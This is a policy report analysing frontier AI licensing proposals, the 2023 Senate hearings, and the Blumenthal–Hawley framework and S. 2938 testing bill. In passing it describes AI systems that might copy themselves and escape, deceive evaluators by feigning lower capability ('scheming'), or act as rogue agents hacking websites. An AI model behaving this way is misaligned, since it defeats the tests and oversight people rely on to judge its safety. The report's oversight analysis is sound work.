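# Frontier AI licensing proposals and the authorization of catastrophic risk

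## What a license is and how a law can authorize a risk

Frontier AI licensing proposals would require companies to get a government's permission before they build or release the most capable AI models. Bills often define these models by the computing power used to train them, and the companies that train them are known as frontier developers. According to a summary by the law firm Pillsbury, witnesses at a US Senate hearing in May 2023 proposed a new agency that would license AI programs that met safety requirements and revoke the licenses of those that broke them. Congress has not passed such a law. California and a few other states have instead required developers to disclose their safety practices, while members of Congress have drafted bills that range from mandatory testing to a ban on the most advanced systems.

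Much of the case for these measures rests on warnings from the developers themselves. In his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic, the company he heads, had foreseen in 2023 and 2024 that AI might help produce biological weapons that threaten millions, or might misbehave on its own in ways that could, in extreme cases, threaten humanity. By September he was calling for an immediate slowdown. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported his worry that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of rogue AI agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI agreed with him. A self-interested warning can still be accurate, though some critics read the essay as a bid for market position, and it may be partly that. Such dangers are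 usually called catastrophic risks, meaning risks of mass death or enormous damage.

Someone who has never used a chatbot could lose their electricity, savings or life to an AI-run cyberattack or an engineered epidemic, and no developer has asked that person's permission. Polls are the main evidence of what the public thinks. In an AP-NORC poll covered by Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), 8 in 10 people wanted AI kept under human control, though respondents had little confidence in either party to manage it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival and 86% favored independent safety standards for AI companies.

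It is less clear how much weight these worries carry in an election. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a survey of 1,502 registered voters in which both Democrats and Republicans wanted the public, rather than Silicon Valley billionaires, to decide AI's future. The same voters ranked AI last among 13 issues they cared about. The survey came from an interested party, a new organization that Alex Bores launched after the AI industry opposed his failed run for Congress. Like any poll, it recorded opinions and gave respondents no power to refuse anything.

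### How a license works

A license is permission from a public body to do something the law otherwise forbids. It usually carries conditions and can be withdrawn. Drug approval is the familiar American example, and people in the AI debate often cite it. Gary Marcus, a New York University professor, suggested the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as a model at the 2023 hearing. According to Tech Policy Press, some Trump administration officials spoke of an "FDA for AI" in 2026.

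govinfo's *New drugs*, the official text of the drug-approval statute, begins with a prohibition. Nobody may put a new drug on the interstate market without an approval in effect. The drug need not be dangerous and the company need not have done anything wrong; selling is illegal by default. To change that, the company files an application with full reports of its safety and effectiveness studies, the drug's composition, the manufacturing methods and the proposed label. The Secretary of Health and Human Services, in practice the FDA, then has 180 days to approve the application or offer the company a hearing, unless both sides agree to take longer.

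The applicant must show that the drug is safe. The Secretary must refuse approval if the tests show that the drug is unsafe, if they fail to show that it is safe, or if there is too little information to tell. A drug can count as safe even if it causes some harm, because the statute directs the agency to weigh benefits and risks within a structured framework. Many approved drugs kill a small number of the people who take them, and when the agency approves such a drug, it decides that the benefit justifies those deaths.

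Approval covers a drug for the uses on its label and requires the company to keep records, report what it learns, and let officials see and copy the records. A company can lose its approval if it refuses access or does not fix a faulty factory after a written warning. The Secretary must withdraw approval if new evidence shows that the drug is unsafe. Withdrawal normally requires notice and a hearing, but if there is an imminent hazard to public health, the Secretary may suspend approval at once. The Secretary cannot delegate this power. A company that loses can appeal to a federal court within sixty days. The statute gives this right only to the applicant, not to a patient who thinks the agency was wrong to approve the drug.

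Drugs and AI differ on consent. A drug's dangers fall mostly on people who choose to take it, and the statute requires researchers, with narrow exceptions, to obtain consent from subjects in clinical trials. The license therefore adds a second safeguard to the patient's own decision. The first safeguard is missing for a catastrophic risk from AI, because bystanders cannot individually refuse the risk and the public body decides for everyone.

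An AI licensing law would also have to specify the stage at which a developer needs a license. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, distinguished a license to deploy a model widely from a license to develop one. Deployment licenses are more like those in other dangerous industries, but they may come too late for AI, since someone can steal or leak a model before its release. The paper reserved licensing for activities where evidence pointed to large-scale harm and other rules looked inadequate, and it warned that requiring licenses for the systems of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk.

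### Other ways to regulate the same activity

Lawmakers have several tools that superficially resemble a license. The easiest way to tell them apart is by what happens if the government never acts.

| Tool | What the company must do | If officials stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| License | Apply, and wait for approval | The activity remains illegal |
| Registration | Tell a public body who it is and what it is building | The company goes ahead once it has registered |
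| Disclosure duty | Publish or report its safety practices, test results or accidents | The company goes ahead |
| Duty of care | Take reasonable precautions against harming others | The company goes ahead, and a court may later judge its precautions |
| Testing duty | Put the model through set tests | The company goes ahead once it has done the tests |
| Power to block | Stop if officials order it to | The company goes ahead |

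A license is the only regulatory tool that bars a developer from proceeding until officials approve. The other tools treat building or releasing a model as lawful by default, and they attach duties to it or let officials interrupt it. Disclosure is the clearest example, because a developer meets a duty to disclose by publishing its test results, even alarming ones. Amodei lists three state disclosure laws that Anthropic supported: SB 53 in California, RAISE in New York and SB 315 in Illinois.

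Actual bills mix the tools, and their wording can mislead. S. 2938, a 2025 Senate bill, creates a testing duty backed by a heavy fine, although one sentence in the text on congress.wiki sounds like a license. It bars anyone from deploying an advanced AI system unless they comply with the bill's duties, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day. Developers lift that prohibition through their own compliance with an evaluation program. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a draft that combines a duty of care with a power to block. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) covers a purer example of a power to block, in which the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, but the company would not need anyone's approval to start.

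Amodei's own proposal is a borderline case of licensing. He wants qualified third parties to test powerful models for four dangers (cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three) and wants the government to be able to block a model that presents unacceptable risks. He compares this to the Federal Aviation Administration. The comparison slightly overstates the proposal's strength, because an airliner cannot carry passengers until the agency has certified its design, which is effectively a license. A test followed by a possible veto is weaker, because it stops a model only if the government finds the risk unacceptable and acts on that finding.

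Drug law contains both arrangements. A company may start a clinical trial 30 days after sending the agency the required information, unless the agency imposes a "clinical hold", for instance because the drug poses an unreasonable risk to the subjects. If the evidence is unclear, the trial will probably go ahead, but an application to market the drug would fail on the same evidence. Because methods for measuring the danger of AI are immature, this choice of default could matter more than anything else in an AI bill.

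*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, is the clearest current example of a true license. It would outlaw systems beyond a certain level and impose a pause on advanced systems below that level until a new federal body has rules and a process for reviewing models. After that, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), developers would need federal approval before deployment. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, says laboratories would need the permit earlier, when they begin work on advanced AI.

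Federal policy does not currently favor licensing. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of June 2, 2026, invites developers to give the government up to 30 days of early access to certain models. The scheme is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in the section describing it authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

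There are reasonable grounds for reluctance about licensing. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) studied whether disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing were feasible for AI. According to Stanford HAI's summary, *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a licensing system may need a dedicated agency and clear standards for judging models before release, which would take months if not years to set up. Licensing could also burden smaller companies most and leave the market to a few rich ones. The summary adds that many of these objections also apply to the other three tools. Even *Certified Safe* (2024), a report in favor of approval regulation for frontier AI, lists a good deal of groundwork as necessary before such a system takes effect.

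### Authorizing a risk and ratifying one

A license changes the legal standing of any danger that remains after approval, because a public body has now permitted what the company had been imposing on its own account. In this report, authorizing a risk means deciding in advance, by law, that people may be exposed to a stated risk without each having agreed to it. Ratifying a risk means officially approving it after the developer has, in substance, already decided how large it will be and that it is acceptable.

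Suppose a legislature debates how much danger from AI the public should bear, and decides that no company may release a model unless outside testers estimate its yearly chance of causing a thousand deaths at below one in a million. The licensing agency rejects a model that the testers estimate at one in a hundred thousand, then approves it after the company adds enough safeguards to meet the limit. The legislature has authorized the remaining risk. People who never agreed to that risk may still die from it, but representatives they can vote out set the limit before the company applied.

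Now suppose the statute only requires the agency to check that each applicant has a written safety policy and follows it. One company's policy sets the tolerable risk at one in a thousand. An inspector confirms that the policy is complete and that the company has followed it, and the agency issues the license. This license may look identical to the first one, but here the company chose the risk limit and the agency ratified it.

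Nobody can yet measure a model's danger as precisely as these invented figures suggest, and real statutes tend to fall between the two cases. Congress gave the FDA the word "safe" and a list of grounds for refusal, without a numerical limit, and left the weighing to the agency. This is an example of delegation, in which a legislature hands a decision to an agency with more or less guidance on how to make it. A legislature that delegates with real guidance can still authorize a risk. With very little guidance, an agency with too few experts of its own may end up adopting the applicant's standard because it has no other.

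Regulatory tools other than licenses authorize risk less clearly. A disclosure law doesn't approve any level of risk, but a legislature that knows of a danger and requires only disclosure has arguably accepted it. An agency that could have blocked a model and didn't hasn't approved it either, though the company may well tell its customers that it has.

### Five questions for any proposal

Whether a given law would authorize a risk, ratify it or leave it alone depends mostly on the answers to five questions.

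1. Is the activity illegal until a public body says yes? If not, the developer decides when the risk begins, and officials have to catch up.

2. Who fixes the level of risk allowed? It could be the legislature, an agency, an outside auditor or the developer, and developers' own estimates of the danger differ widely. Definitions matter here as much as standards do. The Sanders–Casar bill, on Wilkins's account, would let the head of the new department decide which systems count as "advanced" and move the threshold over time.

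3. Can the answer be no, and can officials take back a yes? An agency may hold the power to refuse and lack the staff, evidence or political backing to use it. Withdrawal has a technical limit as well. The FDA can have a drug taken off the shelves, but once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, no order will recall every copy.

4. Who may take part or appeal? If AI law copied the drug statute's appeal clause, a developer could challenge a refusal in court, and the people exposed to the risk would have no equivalent way to challenge an approval. How far that damages democratic legitimacy, the quality of a decision that people have reason to accept as made in their name, depends on what one thinks legitimacy requires.

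5. What happens to the developer's liability? A person whom an AI system injures can now try to sue under ordinary state law. A licensing statute could leave that right alone. It could also create a compliance defense, which lets a company escape or reduce liability by showing that it followed the rules, or it could remove the state claim through preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. The Senate draft that Stan described would override state AI laws. If a license also shields the company from suits, the people who never agreed to the risk may have to pay for the harm too.

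## The 2023 Senate hearings that called for a licensing agency

A federal license for AI became a serious proposal in Congress on May 16, 2023, less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. A Senate Judiciary subcommittee heard three witnesses that day and six more in July and September. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. Most of the nine witnesses accepted licensing in some form. They disagreed about what should need a license and said little about how much danger a licensed model could still pose.

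### The proposals of May

Altman gave his fullest answer when Senator John Kennedy asked what each witness would do as king or queen for a day. According to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he would first create an agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and can take the license away. He would then set safety standards, including tests that a model must pass before deployment, such as one that checks whether it can copy itself and escape onto outside computers. Experts from outside both the company and the agency would audit the model against the standards. Altman also agreed with Senator Lindsey Graham that the agency should be able to put a company out of business.

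Senator Jon Ossoff asked where a licensing law should set its threshold. Altman said computing power would be the easiest measure, but he preferred to base the threshold on what a model can do. He suggested covering models that can manipulate people's beliefs or behavior, or help create new biological agents. He did not think the models of 2023 needed a licensing agency; he proposed licensing for models approaching artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can.

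Marcus wanted a safety review like the FDA's before a product reached something like 100 million people. The developer would have to make a "safety case", an argument that the product is safe and that its benefits outweigh its harms, and qualified outsiders would examine it. He also wanted an agency that monitors products after release and can recall them, and more money for safety research. His review would depend on how many people a product reaches, whereas Altman's license would depend on how powerful the model is. Altman's trigger seems better for catastrophic risk, because a handful of users is enough to make a biological weapon.

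Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, thought Congress should regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. She wanted the strictest rules for the most dangerous uses, companies to assess and disclose the effects of their systems, and existing agencies to do most of the enforcement. When Graham pressed her on licenses, she conceded that some tools might need one. Her approach suits a program that screens job applicants, which has a definite use and user. It is harder to apply to general-purpose models because, as Senator Mazie Hirono pointed out, the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud. Rules about uses would also do little to stop the worst ones, such as starting an epidemic, because people planning them would not disclose their intentions.

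### What the license would guard against

The May hearing dealt mostly with elections, jobs, copyright and privacy. When asked for his worst fear, Altman said the industry might "cause significant harm to the world", but did not describe how.

The July witnesses were much more specific. In that hearing's transcript, also titled *Oversight of A.I.* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2024), Amodei said a six-month study by Anthropic and biosecurity experts had found that AI tools could already supply some of the hard-to-find knowledge needed to make biological weapons, though incompletely and unreliably. He saw a substantial risk that AI systems would fill in all the missing steps within two to three years. He therefore wanted new models to have to pass a battery of safety tests before release, including some run by third parties and by national security experts in government. He did not mind whether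 a new agency or an existing one oversaw this. He spoke of testing and auditing rather than licensing, but if officials decided whether a model had passed, the result would be much the same as licensing.

Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist who helped invent modern deep learning, explicitly asked for licenses. These would require people and organizations to evaluate and reduce potential harm and allow independent audits, and the rules would restrict systems that posed unacceptable risk. He calculated that the right regulation could make a rogue AI perhaps 100 times less likely, but he gave no starting probability, and the remaining risk depends heavily on it. If the chance were 10% without regulation, it would be one in a thousand with it, which is still very high for a disaster on that scale.

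Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, also supported licensing but emphasized forced recalls more. If a system broke a rule, such as by helping terrorists build biological weapons, it would come off the market until its maker could show that this would never happen again. Russell thought the threat of going out of business would push companies to understand their own systems. That seems plausible for failures that do limited damage and give warning. A recall is less useful when the first failure kills thousands of people, which is the main reason to want permission in advance.

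By September the two senators had published a legislative framework that included licensing. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, supported it. In the hearing transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2025), he compared a license for advanced models and high-risk applications to a driver's license. He called licensing indispensable in certain high-risk scenarios but said it would not solve every problem, since agencies such as the FDA would still have to judge AI in their own fields. Akin's *Senate Judiciary Committee Holds Hearing on Oversight of AI* (2023) reports that Smith also wanted to license cloud infrastructure providers, the companies that rent out computing power.

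William Dally, the chief scientist of the chipmaker NVIDIA, accepted stricter licensing for AI services in high-risk sectors, but he called uncontrollable artificial general intelligence "science fiction". He said people would always decide how much power to give a model and could keep a human between its output and any serious harm. This is good advice for a power company, but someone who wants to cause harm will not follow it. It also does not help if a system gets around the human, which is what worried Bengio and Russell.

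Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, said that audits, assessments and certifications were necessary but that companies could reduce them to box-checking. He also warned that lawmakers who went straight to guardrails would skip the question of whether a particular system should exist at all, giving emotion recognition and biometric surveillance in public places as examples. The same question applies to frontier models, because a licensing statute assumes that the activity should go ahead once the applicant meets the conditions. The legislature therefore has to settle whether the public would accept the activity at all before it designs a license.

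### How much risk, and whose decision

Russell came closest to naming an acceptable level of risk. As he recalled it, nuclear reactor designers once had to show that a major core accident would happen no more than once in 10,000 years. The standard later rose to a million years and then to ten million. He did not propose a figure for AI, and he said the scientific understanding behind such figures was in its infancy. Amodei warned that the regulatory machinery would be a "rubber stamp" if nobody could measure the risk.

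No witness at the May or July hearing said what chance of catastrophe a license should tolerate. Altman proposed that auditors compare each model with "stated safety thresholds", but he did not say what the thresholds should be. This was partly reasonable, because a number that nobody can check is not much use. Still, someone has to decide when a model is safe enough, and in 2023 that was the developer. Senator Chris Coons asked Altman how OpenAI made the decision. Altman replied that after training GPT-4, the company had spent more than six months testing it and "deciding also what the standards were going to be". He later told Hawley that OpenAI wanted to build on those standards. An agency that adopted them without setting its own limit would be accepting OpenAI's judgment of how much risk is tolerable.

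The witnesses gave the public a small role. Altman said the values AI systems follow should come broadly from society and governments, which concerns how a model behaves more than how much danger people should accept. Marcus wanted independent scientists to examine models before release. A few advocacy groups and one member of the Alphabet Workers Union sent letters for the May record. No witness at the May or July hearing proposed a vote, a public hearing or a right of appeal for the people a licensed model might harm.

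Hawley expected an agency to fall under the control of the companies it regulated. He suggested letting injured people sue instead, which would have given individuals more power. Marcus answered that lawsuits can take a decade or more. A right to sue also gives people no say over the risk before they are hurt, although the prospect of a very large judgment might make a company more careful.

### Would a license protect the companies that asked for it?

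Licensing can keep out competitors as well as dangerous products. The journalist Timothy B. Lee raised this objection the week of the May hearing in *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*, published in Understanding AI. He wrote that a license could cement the dominance of companies like Google and OpenAI by making it harder for startups to create foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run. Marcus had told the senators much the same. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor went further in their June 2023 essay *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, arguing that licensing would create a new danger by concentrating the market, because products built on the same few models would share the same weaknesses.

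Altman told the Senate Judiciary Committee that regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other companies in the lead. Startups, individual researchers and open-source projects would mostly stay below the licensing threshold and face lighter rules.

Exempting small developers helps a startup that builds a tutoring app on someone else's model. It helps less if the startup hopes to overtake OpenAI, because success would carry it over the licensing threshold. Altman expected only a few companies to be able to afford frontier training. If he is right, the paperwork for a license would add little to the barrier of cost, as long as training stays expensive. Altman also said that a threshold set in computing power might have to come down as algorithms became more efficient. Lowering it would bring smaller firms under the license, but dangerous models would escape licensing if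 it stayed the same. He conceded that a smaller model can do great harm, so safety was not the only reason for exempting small developers.

His assurance to open-source developers has a bigger gap. Amodei told the Senate Judiciary Committee in July that small and medium open models carried limited risk. He worried that "open source" had come to include very large models whose makers spend tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars on training and then release them without keeping control. Because nobody can recall published weights, a license that required developers to be able to withdraw their models would in effect forbid open release above the threshold. Supporters of open models would see this as a serious drawback, while Bengio, who wanted companies to stop releasing large pretrained models, would see it as a benefit.

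The objection is therefore partly right. A license would probably favor the established companies at the frontier, even with Altman's exemption. That might be acceptable if the danger is great enough, and Altman noted that a small number of leading developers is easier to watch. Lee's other criticisms are harder to answer. He wrote that little work had gone into how the license would operate, and that a system skilled at deceiving people could pass the licensing tests by pretending to be less capable and more benign than it was. Such deception would undermine a license no matter who profited from it. Lee suggested that Congress wait a year or two before passing a major law, and it has now waited more than three years.

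### Asking for permission

Senator Richard Durbin said in May that he could not recall large companies coming before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". OpenAI and later Microsoft asked for a law requiring them to seek permission, and the senators offered to write one. In written testimony in Microsoft's *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (2023), Smith called the senators' framework "a strong and positive step".

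One can read a company's request for licensing as submission to the public. It gives officials the power to refuse the company a license, and Altman accepted that they might also shut his company down. Marcus, a critic of OpenAI's commercial direction, sat beside Altman and said his fear was plainly sincere.

The request can also be read as a search for government approval. Customers trust a licensed product more, and after an accident the company can point out that the government had allowed the product. An exchange in the September transcript of the Senate Judiciary Committee shows the appeal. Hawley asked why parents should trust Microsoft's chatbot with their children. Smith said he was not asking for trust, and that this was why there would be a licensing obligation. Hawley replied that no such obligation existed.

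The executives' sincerity does not settle which reading is correct, because an executive can fear a technology and still propose a system in which his own company's standards become the legal ones. It matters more whether the agency would set its own limit on risk and be able to refuse a license. Blumenthal doubted that a new agency could do this without money and scientific expertise, and told the companies in May that otherwise "you guys will run circles around them".

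Altman later turned against licensing. In May 2025 he told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before the release of powerful AI would be disastrous for America's lead, and he favored a light federal framework. Two months earlier OpenAI had proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government that would spare participating companies from state AI laws. Altman had already warned in 2023 that an agency might slow American industry while China advanced. But he had also said then that licensing would become necessary as models grew more powerful, and by 2025 they were considerably more powerful, so his own argument for a license had become stronger. His support for Amodei's call for a slowdown in September 2026 did not in itself revive the proposal, because companies can slow down without giving anyone the power to refuse them permission.

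## The Blumenthal–Hawley framework and the senators' 2025 testing bill

Blumenthal and Hawley also moved away from licensing, though unlike Altman they never renounced it. In September 2023 they proposed requiring developers of powerful AI to get a license from an independent body. Two years later they introduced a bill that would instead require developers to take part in a government testing program. The bill would bar companies that do not comply from releasing their models. Its text does not support calling this a system of federal approval, as several commentators have, and the bill would authorize risk only if it required such approval.

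### The framework of September 2023

Senator Blumenthal's office published the one-page *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, and licensing is the first of its five parts. Companies would have to register with an independent oversight body if they develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. The first category resembles what Altman had asked for at the May hearing, and the second is closer to IBM's preference for regulating how AI is used.

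To get a license, a developer would have to give the body information about its models and maintain programs for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and reporting adverse incidents. The body could audit applicants and would cooperate with other enforcers. The senators suggested that state attorneys general might share its enforcement powers. They also wanted strong conflict-of-interest rules for its staff, to limit "capture", in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates, and the "revolving door" through which officials move between the two. Hawley had raised the same fear in May.

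The other four parts would apply alongside the license. Companies would be liable for harm through enforcement by the oversight body and private lawsuits. Export controls and sanctions would limit the transfer of advanced models and hardware to China, Russia and other adversaries. Developers would disclose a model's training data, limitations, accuracy and safety, and would give independent researchers the data they need to evaluate it. Consumers would learn when an AI system was making a decision about them and could have a person review it. There would also be strict limits on generative AI involving children.

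The framework has no standard for granting or refusing a license. Its four conditions require a developer to maintain certain programs, regardless of what those programs find. A company with an excellent testing program could learn that its new model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, record the finding, and still meet every condition. The drug statute requires the FDA to refuse approval in the equivalent case. An oversight body working from the framework alone would have to set its own limit on risk or check only that the four programs existed. If it checked only the programs, it would accept whatever level of risk each company had chosen.

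The framework also leaves unclear what a company could not do without a license. The heading refers to a licensing regime, but the first sentence only requires companies to register, and nothing indicates whether a company would need the license before training a model or before releasing it. The conditions suggest that a license would cover a company rather than each model, which fits Brad Smith's comparison with a driver's license. The framework has no provision for revoking a license.

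The framework also provides no public hearing before the licensing body decides, and no appeal afterwards for companies it turns down or people who object to an approval. The closest thing to a public role is a database where anyone could look up models and serious incidents. The database would help people learn about a danger but give them no say in whether a model is licensed.

The one-page framework could not include all the detail of a statute. General administrative law would have supplied some of the missing procedure, such as court review for refused applicants, but it could not have set the level of acceptable risk. The legislature would have had to choose that level or deliberately leave the choice to the agency.

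### The 2025 bill, section by section

Hawley introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) on September 29, 2025, with Blumenthal as cosponsor. Under Section 2, the bill's purpose is to give Congress the test data it needs to design federal oversight.

Section 3 replaces the example of GPT-4 with a numerical threshold, defining an "advanced" system as one that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Ten thousand chips, each performing a quadrillion operations a second, would need about four months to do that much work. The Secretary of Energy may propose a new definition, but it takes effect only if Congress approves it through a joint resolution that becomes law. This keeps Congress in control of who the bill covers, but Congress is slow. The Sanders–Casar bill would instead let the head of a department change the threshold. Biometric Update's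 *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* pointed out that better algorithms can make models much more capable without a matching increase in computing, so some high-risk systems might fall below the threshold.

The same section lists the "adverse AI incidents" that the tests should look for, including loss of control, weaponization by an adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, and "scheming", in which a system deceives its designers or operators, for instance by hiding what it can do. The department would therefore test for the kind of deception that Lee feared would defeat a license. Other entries are much looser. A significant erosion of civil liberties, competition and healthy labor markets counts as an incident. Loss of control covers any case in which a system behaves contrary to its instructions, which, read literally, includes minor errors such as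 a chatbot writing more paragraphs than a user asked for. The list sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage.

Section 4 requires a developer to "participate in the program" and to give the Secretary, on request, whatever the program needs, which may include the model's code, training data, weights and interface, along with details of its design and training. Nobody may deploy an advanced system without meeting both duties. The fine for breaking either duty or the deployment ban is at least $1 million a day, or $365 million over a full year. Biometric Update described this as high enough to hurt even the largest companies. That may overstate the effect on firms that spend billions on computing, although the bill sets no maximum fine.

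The bill defines "deploy" as giving anyone outside the company access to the system, including by releasing it as open source, so a company could use an advanced model internally for months without deploying it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) warns that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. Its favorable post on the bill, *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), called the exclusion of internal use a missed opportunity, because such a system could threaten everyone before its release. The post also criticized the bill for not requiring developers to disclose anything before training begins. The bill gives the government slightly more than this criticism implies, because a company counts as a developer once it takes steps to start a training run, and it must answer the Secretary's requests whether or not it deploys the system. But no clause requires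 a company to announce that it is training something, so the Secretary would have to know what to ask for.

Section 5 would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up the program. The department would "offer" standardized and classified testing, attack models as skilled criminals might, and arrange outside assessments where feasible. Each developer would receive a formal report on the risks found. The department would also recommend ways to contain dangerous systems and draw up options for managing superintelligence, up to nationalization. Within 360 days, the Secretary would have to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent oversight, including standards, certification and licensing requirements, and update it at least once a year. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

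Compared with the framework, the bill has a clear threshold and a penalty, but it drops several safeguards. It replaces the independent body with the Department of Energy, under a cabinet secretary, and omits the conflict-of-interest rules, the duty to report incidents, and the public database. Biometric Update quoted Daniel Ho of Stanford, who considers testing before deployment important but insufficient and also wants adverse events reported so that the government can respond to later problems. The department has expertise in supercomputing and national security, but Coyle (2025), in *Review*, noted that the bill provides no new funding, despite Blumenthal's 2023 warning about underfunded agencies.

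### Taking part in a test and passing it

Commentators disagree about what a developer would have to do to avoid the bill's ban on deployment. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market*, a company could not release a model until it met the bill's "required safety criteria", and would face fines for operating without "government clearance". Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) similarly described "testing and approval before deployment", and quoted Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, who called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". Biometric Update correctly said that developers must participate in the testing program, but later referred to "pre-market approvals".

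Others did not read the bill as requiring approval. MIRI described a duty to disclose information before deployment. Coyle read the bill as giving the department no regulatory oversight of developers. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from Senator Hawley's office, said developers would submit "product information" before they deploy. MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, a statement from a group that supports the bill, referred to submitting systems for testing, with penalties for noncompliance.

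The second group is right that the bill does not create a license. The ban on deployment depends on only two duties, taking part in the testing program and handing over material, and a developer can fulfill both whatever the tests reveal. The bill contains no safety criteria. Its list of incidents could hardly supply them, because almost every model sometimes disobeys an instruction, and a rule against any such behavior would keep those models off the market. The bill also lacks the deadline, grounds for refusal, hearing and appeal that the drug statute provides, most likely because the Secretary never decides whether a model may go on sale. The Secretary's plan must also recommend "licensing requirements" to Congress, which would be an odd instruction in a bill that had already created a license.

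Suppose the department tests a model and finds that it gives an amateur serious help in making a pathogen. The department must send the developer a report that clearly identifies the risk, and it may recommend safeguards. A developer that has cooperated fully can ignore the recommendations and release the model the next day without breaking this law. The department would then describe the finding to Congress in its next yearly update.

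The bill does not clearly require tests to be finished before release. It does not define "participate" and sets no timetable for testing a given model, so a developer that had enrolled and answered every request could argue that it was already in compliance. The department would probably insist that participation includes completing the tests, and a court might well agree, since the program would be nearly useless if companies could release models before testing ended. Neither reading would require a model to pass the tests.

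Ball's phrase does describe one real power. The Secretary can ask for anything "necessary to carry out the program", and a developer may not deploy until it has answered. A hostile Secretary could delay a release for a long time by repeatedly asking for more. This would be an abuse of the request power, and the developer could end the delay by delivering the material or persuading a court that the requests were unnecessary. Coyle made the same criticism more carefully. He called the combination of compulsory disclosure and heavy fines a de facto regulatory scheme and thought it certain to grow into active regulation. It may, but Congress would have to grant the power to refuse, or the department would have to read the statute very broadly to claim it.

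The bill would authorize a risk only if a model had to pass the tests. Each pass would then be an official decision that the public may bear the remaining danger. Congress would have delegated that decision to the Energy Department with almost no guidance, so the department would in practice set the acceptable level of risk. Under the actual text, no official makes that decision. The developer still decides whether the danger is acceptable, but it would have a government report when it does so.

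A company could still benefit from the confusion by truthfully advertising that the Energy Department had tested its model. Customers who had read about "government clearance" might take this for approval, and because the testing is classified, they would have trouble finding out if the model had done badly. A short clause forbidding developers to present participation as endorsement would remove most of this problem.

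### Evidence for a later decision

Supporters can reply that the bill is meant to precede a decision about risk. Hawley said in the press release that it would leave Congress and the public "better informed about potential risks", and MIRI wrote that it "creates understanding today so that we can take action tomorrow". This is the best reading of the bill and a respectable reason for leaving out a pass mark. If Congress set a limit before good tests existed, it would be partly guesswork, whereas a few years of results might show which dangers officials can measure and what limit would be realistic. Congress, whose members voters can remove, would also keep the final decision.

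The plan's slow schedule is a weakness. If the bill had become law the day Hawley introduced it, the first recommendation would have been due on September 24, 2026. Congress would then have had to pass a second law, while developers kept releasing models they had submitted for testing. If Amodei was even roughly right that month to fear a disaster within a year, a program that might gather evidence for seven years could run past the point when that evidence is useful. The yearly updates help somewhat, because Congress would learn of any frightening result well before the program ended.

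The public might also learn less than the senators promised. Blumenthal said in the same press release that the program would provide the public with information, but the bill requires reports only to developers and to Congress. Coyle pointed out that nothing in the bill stops the department from sharing what it receives, voluntarily or under the Freedom of Information Act. But that act exempts classified material and trade secrets, which would probably cover most of the interesting findings. The people exposed to the risk would depend on Congress to read the results and act on them, though a yearly report of serious risks would make it harder for Congress to claim that the decision belonged to the companies alone.

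### The bill in 2026

The Senate referred S. 2938 to its Commerce Committee the day Hawley introduced it, and LegisLetter's tracking page, *S. 2938*, lists no action since. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, included the bill's program in a much larger 2026 draft, the U.S. Senate's *Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence …*, whose title is abbreviated "TRUMP AMERICA AI". Title VI of the draft repeats the duty to participate, the ban on deployment, the daily fine and the testing program almost word for word. Blackburn called this title a "risk-based framework", but she added no pass mark, so a developer would again only need to take part.

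The two senators renewed their push in September 2026 with a letter pressing congressional leaders for a vote, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. They wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" and that swarms of rogue AI agents hacking into public websites had "removed lingering doubts" about the havoc such agents could cause. The letter makes a good case for independent tests, but it somewhat weakens the case for stopping there, since the bill makes most sense while Congress is still unsure how serious the danger is. If the senators no longer doubt that these systems can do great damage, one would expect them to ask for a power to stop a dangerous model. They may have judged that a testing program was the most they could pass.

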